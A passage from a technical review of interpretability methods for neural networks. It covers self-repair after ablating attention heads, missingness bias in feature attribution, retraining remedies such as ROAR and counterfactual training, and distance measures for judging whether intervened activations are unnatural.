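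Rushing and Nanda studied single heads rather than whole layers, and general text rather than factual prompts. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so many comparisons used only the 2% of tokens where a head's effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers, the components after them partly compensated for the ablation, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens there was almost no compensation, and on others the correct token's logit rose after the ablation. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of the effect barely predicted the change in the logit. The neat relation found in the Chinchilla model therefore doesn't hold for single heads on ordinary text.

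### Normalisation

The final normalisation step can produce self-repair even if no later component changes its output. It divides the residual stream by a scale *S*, which is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Take a head in the last layer whose output reaches only the final stream *r*. Let Δ*h* be the change in the head's output and *u* the unembedding vector of the correct token. The logit is *r*·*u*/*S* before the ablation and (*r* + Δ*h*)·*u*/*S*′ after it. Direct effects use the original scale, so ΔDE is Δ*h*·*u*/*S*, and subtracting the first logit from the second gives

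$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, *S*/*S*′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.19.

The ratio *S*/*S*′ exceeds 1 whenever the ablation shortens the stream. This is common because components that promote the same token tend to write in similar directions. If a stream has length 100 and a head's output has length 2 and points in the stream's direction, removing the head gives a ratio of 1.02. If the output were instead at right angles to the rest of the stream, the ratio would be only 1.0002.

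Across several models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100% because the raw values were often extreme, and they treat the figure more as evidence that the effect exists than as a measurement of its size. The share also depends on whether the effect is measured in logits or logit differences. Rescaling multiplies every logit, so it increases the correct token's lead over a rival only in proportion to that lead. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 10 rises by 0.2, but its lead over a rival with a logit of 8 rises by only 0.04. Studies that use logit differences should therefore find a smaller role for normalisation, and the two described below do.

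### Erasure neurons, copy suppression and backup heads

Some later components partly cancel the output of earlier ones. Suppose a head adds 1 to the correct logit, and a neuron in a later layer responds to it by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3 and self-repair is 0.7. Rushing and Nanda call such units erasure neurons and found that a few of them often account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most active one made up for at least 10% of a certain head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Thousands of other neurons changed slightly, in directions that mostly cancelled out.

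Attention heads can also compensate for an ablation. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small's eleventh layer that lowers the logits of repeated words. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict a second "love". The head attends back to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which helps the right answer, "war". On the indirect-object task, this head and a similar one in the next layer lower the logit of the correct name because the name movers have already predicted it by copying it from the prompt. When the name movers are ablated, the two heads have less to suppress, so they lower the correct name's logit less, which partly offsets the ablation. The paper attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to these two heads.

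Backup heads, in contrast, attend less to a name when the name movers have already copied it, and they raise the logit of the name they attend to. Removing the name movers therefore makes the backup heads attend more to the name and copy it. McDougall and colleagues tested whether backup heads respond to the predicted name itself, as the suppressing heads largely do. They deleted the part of the name movers' signal that points towards the name's unembedding vector, and most backup heads hardly changed. Some other part of the signal, which the experiment did not identify, must control them.

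Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide the repair exactly. They zero a set of heads that copy the answer on the indirect-object task and write

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

where *H* is the fall in the logit difference and *D* is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. *R* is the suppression that disappears, *B* is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward blocks, and *N* is the effect of the final normalisation. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, repair came to 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, or 33%, and the other components supplied 0.51, or 53%. That leaves about 14% for normalisation. *B* is a net sum, so a component that does harm after the ablation can hide another that helps.

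### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues applied the same accounting to six Pythia models, which share their training data and its order. They chose ablations that removed a similar direct contribution from each model. They then repeated the ablations with the main backup heads, or both the backup and the suppressing heads, fixed at their outputs from the intact run so these heads couldn't respond. The table gives averages over 2,000 prompts, in logits.

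| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with backup heads held | Fall with backup and suppressing heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

After the ablation, the logit difference rose slightly in the three smaller models, but in the three larger ones it fell by more than half of the amount the ablation had removed. One reason is that the smaller models have more suppression to lose. In the intact 410M model, the two suppressing heads lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model. Backup heads still mattered in the 12B model, where freezing them increased the damage by 0.30. But the net contribution of the responding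 heads was only 0.07, perhaps because the responses of many heads partly cancelled.

The largest model tested has twelve billion parameters, and all the prompts come from templates for one task, so the trend may not hold for other abilities. Still, a larger model may not tolerate an ablation that a smaller model of the same family tolerates.

### Why a model would compensate at all

Ordinary use never removes a head, so it is unclear why a model would learn to compensate for losing one. Kevin Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, because it rewards redundancy. But the Chinchilla model in *The Hydra Effect* compensated despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary. It may still strengthen the effect. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. However, the Pythia models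 also use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, while GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both, so dropout may not explain the difference.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates may occasionally break a component, which would act as a natural form of dropout and favour networks that still work when a component fails. They did not test this.

Another explanation is that the responses are useful in the intact model. Suppressing copies lowers the loss on ordinary text by preventing mistakes such as predicting a second "love". It also reduces the model's confidence. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of their suppressing head turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. A head that suppresses copies will offset the removal of whatever it normally suppresses, even if the model was never trained to cope with damage.

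The iterative inference hypothesis offers a similar explanation for the network as a whole. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional prediction, and many components reduce its remaining error. If several heads can perform the same function, the earliest one performs it, and its output keeps the later ones from repeating it. If that head is ablated, its output is missing, so a later head performs the function instead.

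Rushing and Nanda offer three pieces of evidence for the hypothesis. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names with nothing ablated, so copying is part of what they normally do. The backup heads also begin copying when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally receive. And when Rushing and Nanda added a head's own output back to its input, some heads produced a smaller direct effect, as if their work had already been done. However, other heads produced a larger one, which the hypothesis doesn't obviously predict. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that later layers don't seem to compensate for heads that attend to the previous token or continue a repeated sequence, so the hypothesis describes at most some of what a model does.

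Gupta and colleagues' readings from intermediate layers fit late correction, at least in small models. In the four smallest Pythia models, the correct name's lead rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls back, while in the two largest it peaks at the output. The smaller models may therefore depend more on late suppression, so they would have more of it to reduce after an ablation.

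### Function or by-product of the replacement value

Normalisation is the clearest case of compensation as a by-product, since rescaling follows from the network's arithmetic. Rushing and Nanda compared three replacement values for one head in Pythia-160M that showed the effect well, using the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio *S*/*S*′ was above 1 on 100% of these tokens after zero ablation, 98.75% after mean ablation and 90.66% after resample ablation, so the effect persists even when the replacement isn't zero. A resampled output has a natural length, but it rarely points in the direction of the current residual stream, so it doesn't restore the length that the original output added.

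These percentages measure how often the stream shrank, not by how much. Zeroing can shrink it more than the alternatives do. For a head in the last layer of the same model, where only normalisation could change in response, zeroing sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been raising it too. Other heads showed little difference between the three methods. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation scale at its original value.

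The rest of self-repair needs a different explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that ablation releases an opposition that was already at work in the intact model. They studied four models with seven to nine billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers paired each true statement with a false one and set the core neurons to values along the line between the two. They express each value *v* as a dose,

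$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where *m* is the midpoint of the neuron's two natural values and Δ is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the current one. A dose of 1 is the intact state, 0 carries no information about the verdict and −1 is the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron outputs 4 on a true statement and 6 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 5. For the true statement, replacing the output with 5 gives a dose of 0, while replacing it with 0 gives a dose of 5, which makes the neuron's signal for "true" five times as strong. For the false statement, zeroing gives a dose of −5, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. Resampling gives a dose of 1 or −1, depending on which output is drawn. The same type of ablation can therefore cause later layers to respond differently on different prompts, which may account for some of the variation that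 Rushing and Nanda found.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much 81 later neurons and similar units contributed at each dose. For 68 of them, the contribution changed with the dose, roughly along a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

In 52 cases γ was negative, so the unit supported the verdict more as the core's signal weakened. In the other 16 it was positive, so the unit added to the damage. The responses were roughly linear, as lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at ½ and −½ to within a median of 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump. A unit that contributes nothing in the intact model can still respond linearly. For example, if its own contribution is 0.4 and γ is −0.4, its total contribution is zero in the intact model and 0.4 at a dose of zero.

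Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses the researchers checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the answer here is measured as a difference between logits, and swapping in a partner's value need not shorten the residual stream. The claim that one rule explains self-repair goes beyond the evidence. The main tests cover a single true-or-false judgement, and the researchers chose the 81 units for their links to words such as "truth" and "lie". On the indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line with a negative slope, and the other three followed no line.

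Several results are evidence against self-repair being a general reaction to disturbance. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, in the damage they caused and in how far they shifted the output. Removing these sets didn't make the known backup heads stand out. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports a similar result in an image model, where disturbances of the same size in the same place, but unrelated to what the block had computed, didn't account for the compensation. Self-repair also occurs when heads are degraded but not removed. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten copying heads in Pythia-410M to four bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

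How later layers compensate depends on which signal is lost. All the mechanisms identified so far also operate, or could operate, on ordinary text, so this dependence doesn't make the compensation an adaptation to damage. The value that replaces the ablated component's output mainly affects how strongly an experiment triggers these mechanisms.

Further training can change the amount of self-repair. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair for one name mover head grew steadily as a model was fine-tuned on the indirect-object task, until an abrupt shift. This is a preliminary result for one head, but it means an ablation can have different effects before and after fine-tuning even if the ablated head hasn't changed.

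### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover from a damaged prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers. The models often still predicted the right continuation. Garg and Beck also deleted, replaced or misspelled words in prompts for five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

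To trace the recovery, they patched activations from the clean prompt into the corrupted run, one position at a time. At the first layer of the larger number model, patches at corrupted positions changed the correct logit about twenty times as much as patches at uncorrupted positions. By the fourth or fifth layer, patches at uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the output almost all of the effect came from patching the position that makes the prediction. The language models showed broadly the same pattern.

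Garg and Beck call this recovery related to self-repair but distinct from it. The distinction is sound because an ablation removes a component and leaves the prompt intact, whereas their experiments kept every component and the missing information could often be inferred from the rest of the prompt. They also didn't measure the direct effect of a lost component, so their results can't be used to calculate self-repair as Rushing and Nanda define it. Both kinds of recovery might still rely on the same redundancy between layers.

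In one experiment, they did ablate heads. Removing four, six or all eight heads from a single layer of a number model left accuracy close to its previous level, and they infer that recovery doesn't depend on any one layer's heads. But the result is averaged over layers, which could hide a layer that matters. Later layers might also have compensated for the missing heads.

### Consequences for importance scores

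Self-repair can make an importance score misleading, depending on the mechanism. In the erasure example, the head adds 1 and the neuron subtracts 0.7 in the intact model, so the measured drop of 0.3 is the head's true net contribution and the direct effect of 1 overstates it. With a backup head, a single ablation gives the same drop of 0.3, but this understates the original head's contribution, because that head provides the full 1 in the intact model.

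Compensation can also change how components rank. Suppose one head has a direct effect of 2 and later layers restore 70% of it, while another has a direct effect of 0.8 and later layers restore none. Ablation scores them at 0.6 and 0.8, which reverses their order. Rushing and Nanda think this is a limited problem when researchers only want to know which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error leaves them near the top. Results for borderline components are less reliable, and on narrow tasks later layers may restore the entire effect.

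Backups pose a harder problem, because ablating them one at a time may change nothing. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once with a chosen set *𝒮* of primary heads removed:

$$\text{score}_u = \mathcal{E}(\text{ablate } u \text{ after removing } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{ablate } u \text{ alone})$$

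where ℰ is the size of the change in the output. If a backup's effect is 0 in the intact model and 1 without the primary heads, it scores 1. An irrelevant head scores 0, and so does an important head whose effect stays the same.

On the indirect-object task, this score ranked a known backup head above another head 94.1% of the time. The best score taken from the intact model alone reached 66.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the name movers while holding the heads found this way at their original outputs sharply reduced the logit difference, so these heads do compensate for the ablation. The method finds backups only for a set of primary heads that the researcher already suspects. If that set is incomplete, the primary heads left out may keep a backup inactive.

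## Telling lost information from an unfamiliar state

An ablation can lower a model's performance because it removes information, or because it puts the model in a state unlike any in its training. The same problem arose earlier for inputs, when researchers deleted pixels or words to find out which mattered. If a classifier no longer recognises a dog once the dog's head is blacked out, the head may have been essential, or the unfamiliar black patch may have disrupted the classifier.

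Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out square patches in photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The predictions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. This undermines a common test of explanations of a model's predictions, which removes the regions an explanation ranks highest and counts how often the prediction changes. On ResNet-50, random explanations did about as well as genuine ones.

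### Retraining on the reduced inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every image by estimated importance, replace the top-ranked share with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch on the altered images. Because the new networks were trained on altered images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information rather than unfamiliar inputs.

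Replacing a random 90% of pixels lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and lost information accounts for at most about 13 points of the 76-point fall.

The retrained network is a different model from the original, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as an indicator of which features matter in the dataset, not of how one particular model works. In one of their own tests, Hooker and colleagues built artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and removed the other twelve first. The original linear model deteriorated quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the removal reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for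 retraining, but the original model could well have depended on the twelve uninformative features, even though a retrained model could do without them. All 16 features contained noise from a shared source, so a good linear model would use those twelve to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four.

Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if an importance method always deletes the outline of a bird, the network could learn to identify birds from the shape of the hole.

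Some networks need no retraining, because their architecture allows part of the input to be absent. A vision transformer treats an image as a set of patches, so Jain and colleagues could remove patches instead of painting them black. Its prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. When they retrained the transformer and a ResNet-50 with half the patches missing, the ResNet-50 became much more stable, while the transformer behaved almost as before. How unfamiliar a deletion is therefore depends on the network, the method of deletion and how much is removed.

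### Responses that training never fixed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual statement of the problem too weak. They argue that when a single trained model loses confidence after words are replaced, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. Asking what the model would have done if the altered text had been familiar means asking about a model with different training data.

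Hase and colleagues argue that someone who learns that a word was "important" to a prediction expects this to reflect how the model learned to use words as evidence. The expectation is reasonable if the explanation depends on the training data and the training procedure. But measuring importance requires the model's response to a text with words removed, and if training included no such texts, no data directly shaped that response. The response then depends more heavily on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model prior, meaning the tendencies a model has because of its design and training settings. The explanation therefore doesn't mean what its readers think it means. Hase and colleagues call this social misalignment, a term they borrow from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg.

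One example is a sentiment classifier built from BERT and trained on single words labelled positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with MASK, a special token that stands for a hidden word, and records the change in confidence. Since each input is one word, every explanation compares the real prediction with the same baseline, the classifier's output for MASK, and no labelled example included that token.

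Suppose two training runs both give "excellent" a 0.98 probability of being positive and agree on every other real word. If the first run gives MASK 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90, the importance of "excellent" is 0.48 in the first model and 0.08 in the second. BERT's internal representation of MASK isn't arbitrary, because BERT was originally trained to predict the words that MASK hid. But the classifier was never trained on which sentiment to assign to it.

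The argument applies equally to scores that rate explanations by deleting words. Its weak point is that Hase and colleagues did not measure how much explanations vary between seeds. They inferred the seed's influence from the known sensitivity of neural networks to seeds and settings.

### Five ways to remove a word

They did measure how badly models respond to different kinds of deletion. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models on each of two datasets, SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in one of five ways:

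- setting the attention mask so that no position could attend to the removed tokens
- replacing each token with MASK
- cutting the tokens out and closing the gaps
- replacing their embeddings with zeros
- filling the gaps with words proposed by a language model and averaging the predictions, which they call marginalising

Each method removed the same tokens, so Hase and colleagues attribute any difference in accuracy to how unfamiliar the result was to the model. Accuracy fell least with the attention mask and the MASK token. The better of these two beat the third-best method by up to 5.48 points. For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with the MASK token.

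Marginalising was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural-looking text. Accuracy is probably a poor measure of unfamiliarity here, because an invented word can be familiar and still give false information about the original text, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The comparison was also uneven. Marginalising is slow, so each of its predictions used only one random deletion, while the other methods took a majority vote over ten, which together leave more of the text available.

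### Counterfactual training

Hase and colleagues propose to make reduced texts familiar by including them in training. Each text appears twice in a batch with the same label, once intact and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. They call this counterfactual training. Unlike in ROAR, the model trained on reduced texts is also the one that performs the task.

In BERT models trained on SNLI, the only combination tested for robustness, this raised accuracy on reduced texts by up to 22.9 points. It also nearly removed the differences between the four deletion methods tested, which did not include marginalising because of the compute it requires. With 80% of tokens removed, the attention mask was still 2.23 points better than zero embeddings.

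They measured the loss in accuracy on six datasets and used the same datasets to compare explanations. The last column of the table gives the average fall in a BERT model's confidence, in percentage points, when a random search picks 5–50% of the tokens to remove, aiming for the largest fall.

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy, standard → counterfactual training | Fall in confidence, standard → counterfactual training |
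|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8 → 85.1 | 87.4 → 84.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 74.2 → 73.8 | 55.8 → 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | Results of clinical trials | 58.8 → 57.4 | 42.8 → 26.5 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports a claim | 89.7 → 89.7 | 32.5 → 18.8 |
| MultiRC | Questions that draw on several sentences | 69.0 → 67.8 | 35.3 → 22.2 |
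| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 92.9 → 92.4 | 56.1 → 49.0 |

Accuracy falls by 0.7 points on average. The drop in confidence shrinks on every dataset, by up to 24 points, and Hase and colleagues take this as evidence that unfamiliarity inflates the ordinary scores. They argue that a search can more easily find a deletion that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme when the reduced texts are unfamiliar.

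Alternatively, the new model may depend less on any few words, because counterfactual training rewards it for giving the right answer from a fragment. The two columns describe different models, so the comparison can't separate a better measurement from a change in the model. The method also doesn't help someone understand a model that already exists. Hase and colleagues say they can't guarantee that it removes the influence of seed and prior, partly because the random deletions used in training differ from those an explanation method chooses.

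*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes correcting a model's outputs instead of training on reduced inputs. In its example, masking parts of a medical scan pushes a classifier towards "healthy" even when the tumour is still visible. The correction undoes this shift, but restoring the overall balance of classes doesn't by itself show that the model is using the tumour.

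### The case for unrealistic inputs

In a debate about Shapley values, some researchers defend testing models on inputs that could never occur. Shapley values divide a model's output among its input features. To calculate them, researchers reveal the features one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each one changes the expected output. They fill in the features not yet revealed either from cases that match the revealed ones, which keeps the input realistic, or from the whole dataset, which can produce impossible combinations.

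Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the second option with a function that ignores one of its inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

Suppose a function outputs *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *x*<sub>2</sub> always equals *x*<sub>1</sub>. On the input (1, 1), the output is ½ above its average. If we replace unrevealed features with realistic values, revealing *x*<sub>2</sub> first also reveals *x*<sub>1</sub>, so each feature gets a credit of ¼, although the function never uses *x*<sub>2</sub>. If we instead draw the replacements from the data at large, *x*<sub>1</sub> gets the full ½ and *x*<sub>2</sub> gets nothing. This requires evaluating the function at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur, because realistic inputs alone can't be used to determine which feature the function uses.

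Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on the question. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then reset each applicant's most important features, as ranked by each method, to the average. The predicted risk fell much further with the ranking from the method that breaks dependencies, so this method is better for an applicant who wants to change the bank's decision. They also simulated patients' responses to a drug from the activity of 40 genes out of 1,000. The method that respects dependencies recovered more of the 40, because the model did not rely on some useful genes that were correlated with others.

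Opponents object that a test on impossible inputs depends on how the model extrapolates. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Changing one feature alone then produces an input the model learned little about. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) recounts an experiment with models that based every decision about real people on a sensitive feature such as race. Changing the models' behaviour only on unrealistic inputs was enough to make the explanations assign that feature no importance. The defence by Janzing and colleagues therefore holds for claims about the whole function, but such claims may reveal little about how the model treats the inputs it receives in practice.

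### From inputs to components

The central step in Hase and colleagues' argument, that no training example fixed the response, carries over to activations inside a network. Take again the two activations that training only ever produced as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and suppose a later unit should output 2 in the first case and −2 in the second. The unit computes

$$y = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2$$

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its activation, and the two activations are always equal, so both weights change by the same amount. Training brings their sum to 2 but leaves the difference between them at its random initial value. One seed might end with weights (1, 1) and another with (3, −1). The two networks give the same output in every natural state. But if a researcher sets *h*<sub>2</sub> to zero when both activations are 1, the output falls from 2 to 1 in the first network and rises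 from 2 to 3 in the second. The ablation suggests that *h*<sub>2</sub> supports the output in one network and opposes it in the other, although the networks differ only because of their random seeds.

The model prior has a similar effect. Many training procedures include weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. It would shrink the difference until both networks had weights close to (1, 1), so the result of the ablation would depend on a training setting. In a real transformer, activations are seldom so perfectly correlated, and the data constrain most responses at least loosely.

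The example also shows that the defence of unrealistic inputs is partly right. The ablation correctly reveals that the second network has a negative weight on *h*<sub>2</sub>, which no natural state would have shown. This supports a claim about how the network is wired, but not the claim that it learned from its data to count *h*<sub>2</sub> against the output. Park and colleagues limit their claims about zeroed attention heads in a similar way.

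The analogy is weaker on unfamiliarity, because MASK never appeared in the sentiment classifier's labelled data, whereas ablating a component may leave the inputs to later layers within their usual range. Zero is a normal output for a head that adds nothing on most prompts. Even a head that always contributes is one term in a long sum, and removing it may change the residual stream less than switching to another prompt would. A small change can still matter if a later layer is sensitive to that direction, so neither the kind of ablation nor its size is enough to determine how unfamiliar the resulting state is to later layers. Training with parts randomly switched off would also expose a model to some ablated states.

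One partial check is to test whether the damage is limited to related tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers found the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effect and replaced their values with those from an altered version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Replacing the values with means or zeros gave similar results. This is good evidence against general disruption, which should have lowered accuracy in every domain. But the ablation may still have put the models in an unfamiliar state on the tasks that suffered. Neurons chosen for grammar, for example, may hardly be active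 during arithmetic, so replacing their values could disturb the model on grammar tasks while barely changing how it does arithmetic.

Another finding depended on the replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampled values but in none with mean values, and it disappeared with zeros. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation. The result with zeros adds little support, because zeroing 71–95% of the connections left the larger models with less than 0.4% accuracy, which is too low for any circuit to show an advantage.

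Roll and colleagues apply Hase and colleagues' argument to language models when they call a lesion a stress test. In their data, the symptom profiles of the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, which began from different random weights, had an average cosine similarity of 0.936 after attention lesions and 0.944 after feed-forward lesions. If the seed mainly determined the responses, the profiles should have differed more. Part of the similarity comes from symptoms such as repetition loops that are common in all the models, including intact ones. The three families also share most of their architecture, so their agreement is evidence against the seed as the main cause of the symptoms, but not against the model prior.

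## Measuring how far an intervened state lies from natural ones

To check whether an intervention produces unfamiliar internal states, a researcher can run the intact model on ordinary text and save the residual stream at one layer as a sample of natural states. The researcher can then measure how far the intervened states lie from that sample. The result depends on the measure used, because each one is insensitive to certain kinds of departure.

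### Four measures

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from an intervened state to the closest saved natural state. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the natural region, but it depends on how many states the researcher saved. With hundreds or thousands of dimensions, even an unsaved natural state may lie far from every saved one. The measure also weights all directions equally, so ordinary variation in a few very large entries can mask an abnormal change in a small one.

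Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each direction relative to its natural variation:

$$D(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)}$$

Here *v* is the intervened state, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the natural states. *HOLE* (2025) explains that this distance equals ordinary distance after whitening, a transformation that removes correlations and gives every direction a variance of one. A change of 1 counts as 10 along a direction in which natural states typically vary by 0.1. But the mean and covariance may describe the natural states poorly. If a component outputs only 4 or 6, equally often, the value 5 is the mean and so has a distance of zero, even though the component never outputs it.

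The local principal-component residual describes the natural region piece by piece. Around each natural state *x<sub>i</sub>*, the researcher finds the few directions that account for at least 95% of the variation among its neighbours. The residual is the part of the displacement from *x<sub>i</sub>* to *v* that lies outside those directions. Grant and colleagues take the smallest value over all the natural states:

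$$D_{\text{local}}(v) = \min_i \lVert (I - P_i)(v - x_i) \rVert$$

where *P<sub>i</sub>* projects onto the local directions. This measure can follow a curved region, but a state can move any distance along the local directions without raising it.

The earth mover's distance between two sets of states is the smallest average distance that the states in one set would have to move to coincide with the other set. Because it is an average, it can hide a few extreme cases. If one state in a hundred moves by 50 units and the rest stay put, the distance is at most 0.5. The measure also ignores which prompt each state came from. If an intervention shuffled the natural states so that every prompt received another prompt's state, the two sets would be identical and the distance would be zero, even though every prompt would have the wrong state.

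The table shows the three single-state measures for an invented example where the natural states form a dense ring of radius 1 around the origin.

| State | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis | Local residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), on the ring | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| (0, 0), the centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), outside the ring | 0.41 | 2 | 0 |

Mahalanobis distance is lowest at the centre, where no natural state lies. The local residual is zero at (1, 1), because that point is on the ring's tangent at (1, 0). Nearest-neighbour distance separates both points from the ring, but only because the sample covers the ring densely, which is rarely possible in a large network.

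### Calibrating the threshold

In the table, the natural states have a Mahalanobis distance of 1.41, which is the square root of the number of dimensions. The same rule holds for Gaussian activations in *d* dimensions. Whitening turns such an activation into *d* independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared distance is the sum of their squares, which follows a chi-square distribution:

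$$D^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{d} z_j^2 \sim \chi^2_d, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D^2] = d, \qquad \text{Var}(D^2) = 2d$$

A typical natural state lies about √*d* from the mean. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so the typical distance is 27.7, and 95% of states lie between 26.3 and 29.1. A state at a distance of 15 would also be abnormal because it is much closer to the mean than natural states are, so the threshold needs both a lower and an upper limit.

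A distance threshold can be useless if it ignores the number of dimensions. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. By default, the library flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. This limit would be sensible in one dimension, where about 5% of natural values exceed it. In the 4,096 dimensions of Nadaf's two test models, a typical Gaussian activation would have a distance of 64, so the library would flag practically every natural state. Computing the distance also requires a good estimate of the covariance. With fewer than 4,097 saved states, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse unless the researcher adjusts it.

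Other fields calibrate the same measure more carefully. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a materials-science study, compares squared distances over 15 variables with the chi-square distribution for 15 dimensions and discards points beyond the 97.5th percentile. It describes this as a heuristic screen, not a formal boundary. Activations are seldom exactly Gaussian, so it is safer to set the limits from the distances of natural states held out of the sample. The other three measures need such a baseline too, since two samples of natural states also differ.

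### Swapping coordinates between natural states

Patching can create an unnatural state even if every number it inserts is natural, as Grant and colleagues prove with a simple geometric case. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius *r*. A patch keeps the second coordinate of a target state and takes the first coordinate from a source state:

$$\hat{h} = \left(h_1^{\text{source}},\; h_2^{\text{target}}\right)$$

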